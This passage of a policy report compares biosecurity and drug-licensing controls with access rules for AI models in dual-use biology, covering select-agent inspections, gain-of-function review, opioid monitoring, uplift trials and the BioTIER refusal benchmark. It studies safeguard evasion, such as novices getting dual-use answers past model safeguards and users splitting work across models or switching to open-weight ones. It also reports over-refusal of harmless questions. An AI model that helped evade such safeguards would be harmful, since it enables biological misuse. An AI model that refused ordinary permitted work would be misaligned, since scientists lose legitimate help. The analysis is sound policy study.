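In 2024 the programme received two requests that met the definition, both for versions of botulinum toxin, and approved them. With so few requests, a reviewer can spend weeks on each. But two approvals are not evidence that the review stops bad experiments. Its main effect may be to discourage scientists from proposing them, which the figures would not show.

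### Inspections, losses and releases

The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, some of them unannounced. That is nearly one for every registered institution, though some inspections were of new applicants and some institutions may have had more than one. Britain's export inspectors, by comparison, reach few new holders of general licences. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days.

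Officials did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024. They referred one institution for investigation over its inventory and records, and another began a formal plan to correct its failings. The programme concludes that most institutions comply, but it bases this on the small number of compliance problems in its annual report. Britain's published inspection grades are better evidence because they also cover companies that broke the rules but received only a warning.

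Institutions reported nine losses and no thefts. One institution later recovered its missing material, and the programme traced the other eight losses to record-keeping errors, such as staff using up a sample without updating the inventory. The absence of reported thefts is less reassuring than it would be for a material that cannot multiply. Inventories record the number of containers, so an insider might take a trace of a living microbe and grow more from it without changing the count.

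Laboratories also filed 273 reports of releases, a term that includes needle pricks and spills that expose a worker. Registered institutions filed 83 of these, and unregistered laboratories filed the other 190. The unregistered laboratories were mostly places such as hospitals that test samples without knowing what they contain. In total, 945 people received medical monitoring or treatment, 876 of them through unregistered laboratories, and nobody fell ill. Licensing did little for the workers at unregistered laboratories, because those laboratories had not set out to handle a select agent. The rules require a laboratory that discovers one to report it and, usually within seven days, destroy it or transfer it to a registered institution.

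### Four reviews of dangerous research

A list of dangerous agents offers less protection when a scientist makes a milder pathogen more dangerous. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait, and most of it is harmless. The dispute is about the small part that could produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that this work had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread, but that experts disagreed on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. There was broad agreement that it carries risks of accident and misuse.

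The US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set up a case-by-case review, under which funding agencies were to refer risky proposals to a departmental panel. The panel reviewed four projects in total, according to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, published by the HHS office for emergency preparedness. All four had already passed scientific peer review. The panel accepted two influenza projects with changes to reduce risk, after finding no safer way of answering the same question equally well. The other two projects were referred in 2019 and 2024, and the panel rejected the pathogen-enhancing parts of both.

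Only the most worrying proposals should have reached this panel, which may explain why it rejected half of its cases while Britain refuses 3% of applications for individual export licences. Deciding which proposals to send was the harder problem. Agencies had to refer work that was "reasonably anticipated" to create or involve the most dangerous pathogens. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds* explains that in January 2023 government auditors concluded that officials could interpret this standard differently, so HHS could not be sure that it was reviewing every project it should. GAO reports that, as of December 2025, HHS had still not acted on the auditors' recommendation for standard terms. The four reviews therefore cannot show whether dangerous proposals were rare or whether agencies failed to refer them.

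An AI company could make the same mistake with its top tier. Even with excellent reviewers for the riskiest projects, it might miss most of those projects if a classifier or a junior employee decides which ones the reviewers see.

### The policy of July 2026

A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, suspended funding for the affected projects in June. The science office missed its September deadline. A geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The replacement appeared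 on 28 July 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Research meets the definition if it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and is also capable of serious harm to society. Research that might meet the definition needs case-by-case review. The policy applies to any harmful biological agent, whether or not it is on a list.

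To get federal money for a borderline study, the influenza laboratory's lead scientist would first decide whether the work might meet the definition of dangerous research and sign a statement recording her decision. If it might, she and a committee of at least five experts at her university weigh the risks and benefits. If the funding agency is still interested, the scientist and the committee write a fuller assessment and a plan for changing the experiments to avoid anything prohibited. A single national review body then makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency. Once the work begins, the university committee checks it at least once a year. If the work turns out to meet the definition, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

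The policy partly fixes the weakness in the earlier referrals. Scientists must now sign a statement even when they think their work is safe. The review body may audit up to 25% of these negative statements each year, but the policy sets no minimum. A scientist who makes a false statement can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, and so can the university. Scientists must also still judge whether their work is potentially dangerous. The test is whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood", and honest experts could easily disagree about that.

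The new review has barely started. The government was supposed to set up the review body by mid-October 2026, but in early December ASPR had posted no reviews under the policy and was still promising details of how the body would work. Funding agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review body are in place, so most borderline projects probably still cannot get federal money. Like the American export slowdown, this shows that case-by-case approval can become a temporary ban when nobody is available to decide.

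Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern. A scientist may use software to design a new form of a biological agent without this review, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make it. Our virologist could therefore question an AI model for months before any federal reviewer saw her project. Until then, the model's owner may be the only outsider able to object. Institutions with no federal funding are only encouraged to follow the policy, and the government says it would need new legislation to stop all such work.

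### Registration and order forms for drugs

US law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I contains drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin and LSD. Schedule II contains prescription drugs with a high risk of abuse, including the opioids oxycodone and fentanyl. Manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies, doctors and researchers must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which had more than 1.8 million registrants by 2019. Each registration covers a kind of activity and a set of schedules. Pharmacies and doctors renew every three years, and distributors and researchers every year.

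A pharmacy must complete an order form (DEA Form 222) or sign an electronic equivalent each time it orders a Schedule I or II drug. The supplier checks the form and the pharmacy's registration, then ships the drug. No DEA official has to approve the order or consider whether the pharmacy needs the quantity ordered. For an electronic order, the supplier reports the sale to the DEA within two business days, usually after the drugs have left the warehouse. The form creates a record and prevents unregistered buyers from buying openly. For imports and exports of these drugs, however, the DEA must issue a permit for each shipment.

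Manufacturers and distributors also report their sales of Schedule I and II drugs, and of some others, to a DEA database called ARCOS at least every three months. Separately, they must watch for suspicious orders and tell the DEA when they discover one. The regulations define these as orders of unusual size or frequency, or orders that depart substantially from a normal pattern. In a 2017 case involving the distributor Masters Pharmaceutical, a federal appeals court upheld the DEA's position that the supplier must then either refuse the order or investigate and resolve its suspicions before shipping. The supplier, which profits from the sale, therefore decides whether each domestic order goes ahead.

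The DEA also limits the total amount of each Schedule I and II drug that manufacturers may produce in a year, but this quota cannot stop one pharmacy from taking far more than its share.

### Research with Schedule I drugs

A scientist who studies a Schedule II drug needs a research registration but no approval of the particular study. For a Schedule I drug, she must also submit a protocol that states the study's purpose and methods, the amount of the drug and how she will keep it secure. The DEA forwards the protocol to HHS, which judges her qualifications and the study's scientific merit, normally within 21 days. To go beyond the protocol later, she must submit a supplement. The extra review makes some sense, since an order for heroin lacks the obvious legitimate explanation of a hospital's order for a prescription drug. But a drug's schedule is a poor guide to the danger of a particular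 study. A laboratory might need a protocol for a few milligrams of a Schedule I chemical but not for a much larger stock of fentanyl, which is in Schedule II.

The HALT Fentanyl Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, permanently placed all fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I. That would have brought many more chemicals under protocol review, so Congress also created a faster route for research with any Schedule I drug. A study qualifies if a federal department such as HHS or Veterans Affairs funds it, or if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed the drug's use in a clinical investigation. A scientist who already holds a Schedule I or II research registration can notify the DEA and start 30 days later. For a scientist without one, the DEA must grant registration within 45 days or begin formal proceedings to refuse it.

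This is close to the notice of intent that Biber and Ruhl describe. It also avoids a duplicate scientific review, since the funder or the FDA has already looked at the study. An AI company could accept a funder's approval of a project and have its own reviewers focus on the risk of misuse. But scientists without federal money or an FDA-approved investigation must still use the slower route, and they are more likely to work at small institutions.

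The Act also reduced the number of separate approvals researchers need. One registration can now cover several nearby sites under the same institution, and colleagues at the same institution can work under one researcher's registration. If the government adds a drug to Schedule I while a registered scientist is studying it, she can continue as long as she applies for the new permission in time. Without that rule, a change in classification could stop her study immediately. AI developers could use the same rule when they tighten a classifier during a customer's project.

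### Seventy-six billion recorded pills

In 2019 *The Washington Post* and the owner of a West Virginia newspaper won access in court to part of the DEA's ARCOS database. The *Post*'s analysis, *76 billion opioid pills* (2019), found that companies had distributed 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills from 2006 to 2012, about 36 a year for every person in the country. The annual total rose from 8.4 billion in 2006 to 12.6 billion in 2012. Registered suppliers sold these pills to registered buyers, and the DEA had records of the sales throughout.

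*Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), a report by the House Energy and Commerce Committee, describes how distributors sent 20.8 million opioid pills to two pharmacies in Williamson, West Virginia, between 2006 and 2016. The town had about 3,000 people, so this was more than 600 pills a year for each resident. An official who saw these numbers would have had ample reason to visit, although high volume doesn't prove a crime. The pharmacies also served people from elsewhere, and some pharmacies have good reasons to order a great deal, such as being near a cancer hospital.

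Advance approval of every order could hardly have solved the problem. The *Post* worked from nearly 380 million transactions over seven years, or more than 200,000 per working day. Reviewing them all would have required over 2,000 teams, each handling 100 cases a day. Software would have had to pick out the few hundred most unusual pharmacies for people to investigate.

### Why the records did not prompt action

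In *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts to Control the Diversion of Opioids* (2019), the Justice Department's inspector general found that the DEA was slow to respond to the epidemic and failed to make good use of its data. Most suppliers sent their reports of suspicious orders to local DEA offices. The database at headquarters held reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors, so an analyst there could not have used it to see which pharmacies were worrying suppliers across the country.

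*Drug Control* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, reached a similar conclusion. It found that the DEA used its transaction data mainly to support investigations it had already begun and did little analysis to find new suspects. The agency therefore had no reliable way to decide which pharmacies to investigate. The report recommended that it make more use of algorithms to find suspicious patterns.

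The inspector general also found failures that better data analysis would not have fixed. From 2013 to 2017 the DEA rarely used its strongest power, an order that suspends a registration immediately. It did not run criminal background checks on every new applicant. It also let manufacturers make much more of the drugs, raising the oxycodone quota by more than 400% between 2002 and 2013. Even if the DEA had detected all excessive supply, its own decision to allow more production would have worked against efforts to limit it.

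The DEA replied that only a tiny fraction of its registrants were involved in unlawful activity, and that it had improved its work against diversion. The first point is probably true, but it doesn't excuse the DEA's failure to find them. A few pharmacies can receive millions of pills each, so regulators need a way to identify them among the honest majority, and the transaction records were the obvious place to look.

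Distributors had less information than the DEA did. A pharmacy could buy from several distributors, each of which saw only its own sales, so an order that seemed ordinary to one might be part of an enormous total. A 2018 law required the DEA to collect suspicious-order reports in one national database and to give distributors information about what their customers bought from others. AI companies face the same difficulty when one person spreads a project across several models. If each host monitors only its own users, none may see enough to become suspicious, and no agency yet holds a combined record.

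## Before-and-after studies of changed approval rules

Licensing records show what happened under one set of rules, but not what would have happened under another. When a government changes its rules, researchers can compare behaviour before and after, ideally also tracking a similar group that the change did not affect. Researchers have studied three such changes in the United States: a more demanding standing licence for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, the end of an extra licence for treating opioid addiction, and an added check each time a doctor prescribes opioids.

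### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

When the laws of 2001 and 2002 extended pathogen controls from transfers to possession, many scientists feared that the burden would drive people out of the field. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, tested this by analysing papers on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus published before and after the change. They excluded papers the rules could not affect, such as reviews, and took funding totals from two databases of federal grants. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a disease-causing bacterium not on the select-agent list.

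| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper, after ÷ before | The same, relative to *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 | 1 |

Dias and colleagues describe this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select-agent research. But the cost per paper also rose by half for *Klebsiella*, which needed no licence. Adjusted for that increase, the cost per paper rose 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

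Even these smaller figures probably overstate the rules' effect. Funding surged after the anthrax letters, and a field that suddenly receives far more money will spend some of it on buildings and training that produce no papers for years. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) notes that the team could not match grants to particular papers. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, adds that the study did not account for the type of research. Experiments on primates in high-containment laboratories cost much more than work on cells in a dish, and the new money may have paid for more of the expensive kind. Morse worked at the CDC, which enforces the rules, but his objection is a good one. He also points out that universities were making scientists charge more of their salaries to grants, but this is less of a problem because it should have raised the cost of *Klebsiella* papers too.

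Anthrax and Ebola came under the same laws, so the gap between 3.7 and 1.5 needs explaining. More of the new money may have gone to anthrax, the agent in the letters, or Ebola laboratories may have had less to change because their security was already heavy. The first explanation would suggest that the rules impose little burden, and the second that they impose a heavy one on anyone starting from ordinary security. The publication data cannot distinguish between the two.

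Researchers did not leave the field in the large numbers that had been feared. More papers appeared each year, more people wrote them, and more institutions worked together. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports that the US Army became much more collaborative. The evidence on collaboration with foreign researchers is mixed. Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, quotes Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, as saying that the laws inhibited work between American and foreign authors. The published results show that such work grew for Ebola and shrank only for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The rules mainly restrict live, virulent bacteria, so it would be odd if they had caused this decline.

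Newcomers make these results harder to interpret. Authors left select-agent research faster than before, while departures from *Klebsiella* research did not speed up. Paperwork may have driven them out, or, as Morse suggests, many may have been graduate students who finished their degrees and moved on. Newcomers can also keep the number of authors high while experienced people leave, and they probably publish less per dollar while they learn.

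Interviews give a better idea of which steps took time. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant that in 1998 she waited about a month for clearance to enter a highest-containment laboratory. By 2010 a new colleague waited six to nine months just to start training at the next level down. The Army adds its own requirements, so civilian laboratories may have been quicker. Other scientists told Casman that the paperwork doubled the time their work took.

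Later research has added more testimony than measurements. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) spoke to researchers, public health laboratories and companies, who told them that some institutions had given up select-agent work because of security costs and growing paperwork, and that many had cut staff numbers and visits by outside scientists. Berger and colleagues could not say how common this was, and found little or no quantitative data on lost expertise. Consistent with their account, the number of people cleared for access fell by about a third, from 13,171 at the end of 2012 (Morse) to 8,902 at the end of 2024, though changes in funding or in the list of agents could also explain the fall.

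Evidence from France suggests the same but is no stronger. Goossens (2024), in *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur*, recalls that French rules came to cover any sample that might contain more than 500 DNA letters from the anthrax bacterium, and that laboratories destroyed collections rather than track them. The Institut Pasteur ended its anthrax research in 2015. Goossens, who worked there, clearly thinks the rules did damage, but he does not say they caused the closure. *Negative impact of laws regarding biosecurity and bioterrorism on real diseases* (2014) argues that such rules seriously reduced collaborations, which is hard to reconcile with the American publication record.

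It is even less clear whether the heavier licence made anyone safer. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and one confirmed loss in 3,412 transfers. These figures cannot be compared with an earlier rate, because the government probably did not have a complete list of laboratories that held anthrax before the change. In a survey of scientists that Morse cites, 93% agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and respondents rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the rules.

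Much of the cost would not carry over to a hosted AI model. The pathogen laboratories paid for guards, cameras, walls and hand-kept inventories, whereas a host records every query automatically. But clearing each new person still causes delay. If clearance takes six months, a visiting scientist on a one-year stay loses half the stay, and a laboratory may stop inviting visitors. Anthropic's cyber programme avoids this at its lowest tier by letting an approved organisation add its own users.

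The study also shows how subsidies can hide a burden. The number of anthrax papers grew because funding grew, even as each paper became more expensive to produce. Anthropic gives scientists credits and free subscriptions, so growing use by licensed laboratories would be poor evidence that its licence imposes little burden.

### The end of the buprenorphine waiver

Buprenorphine treats opioid addiction and prevents fatal overdoses. Until 2023, doctors needed a permission called the X-waiver, in addition to their DEA registration, to prescribe it for addiction. The waiver required eight hours of training for doctors and 24 for nurse practitioners. A specialist quoted in I.M. Matters' *Big barrier to buprenorphine removed* (2023) pointed out that nobody needs eight hours of training to prescribe insulin. According to *At a Crossroads*, the waiver also limited how many patients each prescriber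 could treat at once, to 30 in the first year and eventually to as many as 275.

Congress abolished the waiver, and from January 2023 anyone registered to prescribe controlled drugs could prescribe buprenorphine. Kao-Ping Chua and colleagues found that the number of clinicians prescribing it rose by 11,500 over the following year, or 27%, to about 53,600, according to the University of Michigan's *It's easier now to treat opioid addiction with medication*. The number of patients rose by only about 2%, to around 845,000, in a database covering 92% of filled prescriptions, according to an Associated Press report in the Dayton Daily News. About 48,200 patients began treatment in December 2023, compared with 46,500 a year earlier.

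On these figures, patients increased by about 17,000 and prescribers by about 11,500, or roughly one and a half extra patients for each extra prescriber. Before the change, the average prescriber had about 20 patients.

So the waiver had limited who prescribed buprenorphine, but it does not seem to have been what kept the number of patients down. Many clinicians who held the waiver did not use it. A study cited in Behavioral Health Business' *It's Not Magic* (2023) found that about 101,500 clinicians held it in 2022, around 6% of those registered to prescribe controlled drugs. Only about 42,100 prescribed buprenorphine that December. I.M. Matters reports that many prescribers also never reached their patient limits.

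Doctors had other reasons not to prescribe buprenorphine. Clinical Correlations' *Buprenorphine After the X-Waiver* (2024) describes a study of doctors without waivers, whose main reasons were that they did not want many requests for the drug and worried that patients would pass it on. Over a third said that nothing would make them more willing to prescribe it. *The potential impact of clinical decision support* reports that 64% of primary care clinicians without waivers said they would be more likely to prescribe if other obstacles were dealt with. These answers are compatible, but they are weaker evidence than what doctors did when the waiver requirement ended.

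An earlier, smaller change had a similar result. In April 2021 the government dropped the training requirement for clinicians who treated no more than 30 patients. *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* followed 33 communities in four states. The number of waiver holders grew faster in three of the states, but the numbers of active prescribers and patients generally did not increase.

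The main weakness of the 2023 evidence is that the waiver ended everywhere at once, which left no unaffected states for comparison. If treatment would have fallen without the change, a flat trend would hide a benefit. *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* offers a hint of this. Emergency doctors there had been writing about 18 fewer buprenorphine prescriptions each month than the month before. After the waiver ended, the decline was no longer statistically significant, though prescriptions did not rise. The 2021 change had also removed much of the burden for doctors with few patients, and one year may be too short for clinics to set up a new service.

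A study of a Michigan programme had a better comparison group. From 2017 the Michigan Opioid Collaborative offered doctors free consultations and training, expanding gradually across the state's 83 counties. The University of Michigan reports that the numbers of prescribers and patients rose sharply soon after the programme reached a county, with no such rise in counties still waiting. The study ran only to 2020, when the waiver requirement was still fully in force. Practical help therefore seems to have increased treatment despite the requirement, while removing the requirement without that help achieved little. The counties may have differed in other ways, since nobody appears to have assigned them at random.

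Approval rules are more likely to be the main limit on the use of AI models than on buprenorphine prescribing. Prescribing buprenorphine is demanding work for someone else's benefit, and many doctors had not wanted to do it, but the virologist wants the model's answer for her own research. Each time the classifier blocks her, the host also has a record of a request she would otherwise have completed, whereas prescription data do not show which doctors would have prescribed without the waiver requirement. Even so, easier access to a model may do little for the final goal if something else is scarce, as in Glasswing, where repairs could not keep up with the vulnerabilities discovered.

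The unused waivers suggest two precautions. An AI company that wants to show how well its programme serves scientists should report how many approved laboratories use the model, since the number of approvals could be more than twice as high. It should also let unused approvals lapse, because an idle account does not help research but can still be stolen. The studies of the waiver do not settle whether its removal led to more misuse of buprenorphine, so they are evidence about the burden of an extra licence but not about whether it prevents misuse.

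### Making doctors check a database

Most states keep a database of the opioids and other controlled drugs that each patient obtains. Doctors can use it to spot "doctor shopping", where a patient collects prescriptions from several doctors who do not know about one another. At first, most states let doctors choose whether to check it, and few did. In the first year, fewer than one in ten Florida doctors created a login. States then began to require doctors to check it before prescribing. When New York did so in 2013, daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000.

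Buchmueller and Carey (2018), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, compared the two approaches. Medicare is the federal health insurance scheme for older and disabled people. They used a random 5% sample of people with its drug coverage, about 950,000 in each half-year from 2007 to 2013. Seventeen states introduced a voluntary database in that period and ten introduced a mandatory check. The statistical model was

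Y(s,t) = δ(s) + δ(t) + β · P(s,t) + ε(s,t)

where Y is the rate of some kind of misuse in state s and half-year t, and P is 1 once the state has the policy and 0 otherwise. The term δ(s) absorbs lasting differences between states, δ(t) absorbs changes common to all of them, and ε is random variation. What remains, β, is the extra change in states that adopted the policy. This design, known as difference-in-differences, is stronger than the one available for buprenorphine because other states show what would probably have happened anyway.

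Voluntary databases had no detectable benefit. In the 2017 working-paper version, Buchmueller and Carey found that mandatory checks reduced the share of patients who got opioids from five or more prescribers in half a year by 8%, and the share who used five or more pharmacies by more than 15%. Only about 23 in every 1,000 opioid users had five or more prescribers to begin with, so an 8% fall means about two fewer per 1,000.

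The laws also varied in strength. Five states required a check on nearly every patient, three required one only when the doctor was suspicious, and two covered only certain settings, such as pain clinics. Suspicion is a poor trigger because the check is meant to reveal what the doctor cannot otherwise see. The broadest laws had the largest effects on excessive quantities, although the weaker laws also reduced doctor shopping.

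Several tests suggest that the laws caused the change. Misuse generally followed similar trends in both groups of states beforehand, no single state accounted for the result, and the laws had no effect on the use of statins or antidepressants, which people rarely shop around for. The main threat to this conclusion is that misuse may have moved to sources the data don't cover. Medicare claims do not include drugs bought on the street. After a state made checks mandatory, its residents also got more of their opioids from prescribers in other states, whose databases were mostly not linked to their own. Nor can a database expose a patient who gets too much from one doctor, and a third of those with more than seven months' supply in half a year had only one prescriber.

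The drop in doctor shopping did not clearly reduce overdoses. Buchmueller and Carey found a small fall in opioid poisonings that could have been due to chance. Only about 0.2% of opioid users were poisoned in any half-year, so even a sample this large might be too small to detect a worthwhile improvement.

### Patients who moved to heroin and fentanyl

Later research has looked at deaths across the whole population. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* links mandatory checks to about 520 fewer deaths from natural opioids, which include many prescription painkillers, per 300 million people (roughly the US population). Laws on access to the databases had similar results, but were also followed by about 380 more deaths from synthetic opioids, which include illicit fentanyl, and by more deaths from cocaine. People switching to other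 drugs could therefore cancel much of the gain.

The same analysis also associates laws that made naloxone, an antidote to opioid overdose, easier to get with about 1,340 more overdose deaths per 300 million people. It seems more likely that states passed these laws while fentanyl was spreading and deaths were already rising than that the antidote encouraged people to take greater risks. If so, the same timing could have distorted the estimates for the databases.

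Reviews of the wider literature report both benefits and harms. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* concludes that limits on prescribing probably helped reduce risky prescriptions, but may have added to the rise in heroin overdoses from 2010. *Opioid deprescribing* reports that prescription monitoring databases are more effective when their use is mandatory, but cites research linking them to more heroin overdoses and to untreated pain. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program* describes the evidence on fatal overdoses as mixed. Together, these papers suggest that mandatory checks reduced the misuse they targeted and that some people switched to illicit drugs, but the net effect on deaths is uncertain.

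Of the three controls, this one most resembles what an AI host does. Its greatest burden is the time it takes. If each of New York's 40,000 daily searches took three minutes, doctors would spend 2,000 hours a day on them. An automated classifier removes that burden, and the user cannot forget or decline to run it. The finding that broad duties worked best supports checking every query, not just those from accounts that already look suspicious.

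But the database was useful because it combined information from many doctors, and AI companies have no such combined record. A shared list of refusals and suspensions would come closer, and Florida's experience suggests that companies would need to be required to check it. Sharing would also raise privacy problems, especially if a wrongly refused scientist were shut out everywhere.

A blocked AI user can also find a substitute, either by trying a less careful company, much as patients crossed state lines, or by downloading an open-weight model that nobody monitors. An honest virologist who switches gets worse answers and leaves no record of her work. An attacker who switches gets less help if open models are weaker in the relevant field, so the block may still reduce harm, but the host loses its chance to notice him. Street fentanyl was often deadlier than the pills it replaced, but whether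 displaced AI users become more or less dangerous depends mainly on how far open models lag behind the restricted ones.

### When the harm is too rare to count

Doctor shopping was common enough for a 5% sample to detect a change of two patients in every 1,000. Mass harm is too rare to measure this way. Suppose that approved users would cause a serious attack once every 20 years on average, and a government introduces a stricter licence. Even if the licence had no effect, there would be a 61% chance of no attack in the next ten years. It would take about 60 years without an attack before chance became an unlikely explanation (less than 5%), and both the models and the rules will change before then.

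Governments also tend to change their rules in a crisis. The anthrax letters led to the new laws and the new money, and states tightened prescribing rules as overdoses rose. A similar problem arises when AI companies change safeguards at the launch of a new model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1. If researchers then use the model more, it might be because the safeguards are looser or because the model is better.

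A company could get much better evidence about ordinary delays, lost work and breaches by copying Michigan's gradual rollout. Over several months, it could move approved laboratories in random order from project approval to a yearly licence, without changing the model. It could compare their waiting times, completed work and confirmed breaches with those of laboratories still under the old rule. The company would be wise to exclude the most dangerous capabilities.

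## Controlled tests of model safeguards and licence checks

Randomised trials can measure how much a model helps someone do dangerous biology, which largely determines how much harm access rules could prevent. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based tasks. Anthropic has tested its own models with PhD biologists.

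| Test | Participants | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory steps that resemble building a virus | Models and internet against internet only | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of biology problems on a computer | Models and internet against internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
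| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 18 PhD biologists | Written protocol for recovering a virus | 12 with the model, 6 with internet only | Significantly better protocols with the model, but none complete |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Six two-person teams | Plan to protect a crop from disease | Generalists against specialists, all with the model | Two generalist teams beat every specialist team |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Five two-person teams | Plan to protect a crop from disease | Generalists against specialists, all with the model | Specialists slightly ahead |

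### What novices gained

Hong and colleagues ran the strongest of these trials. They assigned people at random, published their plan in advance, and kept the assessors from knowing who had used a model. Participants, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory and no instruction beyond training in safety and in using the models. The models had no safety classifiers, so the trial shows roughly what an attacker could gain after bypassing such classifiers.

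Only nine people finished the core tasks, four with models and five without, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps measured and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

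The gain was much larger in tests done at a computer. Novices using models outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had also attempted. This comparison may favour the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question. Zhang and colleagues also randomly assigned only some of their participants. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

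Together, these trials suggest that in mid-2025 a novice could get good answers but often could not put them into practice. Models have improved a great deal since then. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, but it applies safeguards as if the model could.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold effect in a repeat of Hong's trial with twice the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Even the top of Hong's range is well below fivefold, but the trial used models that are now more than a year old.

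### What experts gained

The trial of Mythos Preview is the best test with experts here, though it was small and Anthropic was testing its own product. The biologists had 16 hours over three days to write a protocol, and graders looked for 18 kinds of error that would each make the whole procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 such errors, compared with 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6. Biologists in an earlier trial averaged 5.6 with the still older Opus 4.5, but they could spread their 16 hours over four days. Differences of one or two errors between models may therefore reflect the people or the conditions.

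Anthropic considered the crop exercise the strongest sign that Mythos 5 could replace rare expertise. The teams finished their plans in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. No team worked without the model to test that estimate. Generalists took the top two of six places, which would happen by chance one time in five if specialist knowledge made no difference. With Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

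Anthropic also found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. An expert may therefore get more from the same answer than a novice. Chan and colleagues expect specialists to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with problems, while experts in neighbouring fields can use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge.

When a programme admits people on their scientific record, a PhD and a list of papers help to show that an applicant has a legitimate use for the model, but they also identify people who could do more harm with it if they meant to. If models close the gap between generalists and specialists, a programme that admits any qualified biologist also gives many people help in fields where they have never worked. Tying access to a declared project would limit this more than requiring a credential would, provided the host checks that use stays within that project.

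The experts in these trials did not have to carry out the protocol in a laboratory. MCNAIR, an external reviewer of Anthropic's risk assessment of Mythos 5.1, also points out that most of the assessment depends on weaknesses that people found while testing the model. Different testers, or the same testers with more practice, might get more out of the model.

### Sorting questions by who may ask them

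*BioTIER*, a benchmark published in July 2026, tests whether models refuse the right questions. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand and sorted them into sets according to who should get an answer. Each prompt went through three rounds of review.

| Set | Prompts | The public | Verified researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Refuse | Answer, with institutional oversight |
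| Related Biology | 144 | Answer | Answer |

Some researchers who test safeguards would still need access to the first set. The second set covers work that a virologist might do every week, such as measuring how much virus a sample contains. The third set includes ordinary biology and 60 harmless questions on subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as epidemiology and the history of biological weapons.

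SecureBio, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Three smaller AI models then voted on whether each response contained what the user had asked for. On the first two sets combined, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model, to 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%.

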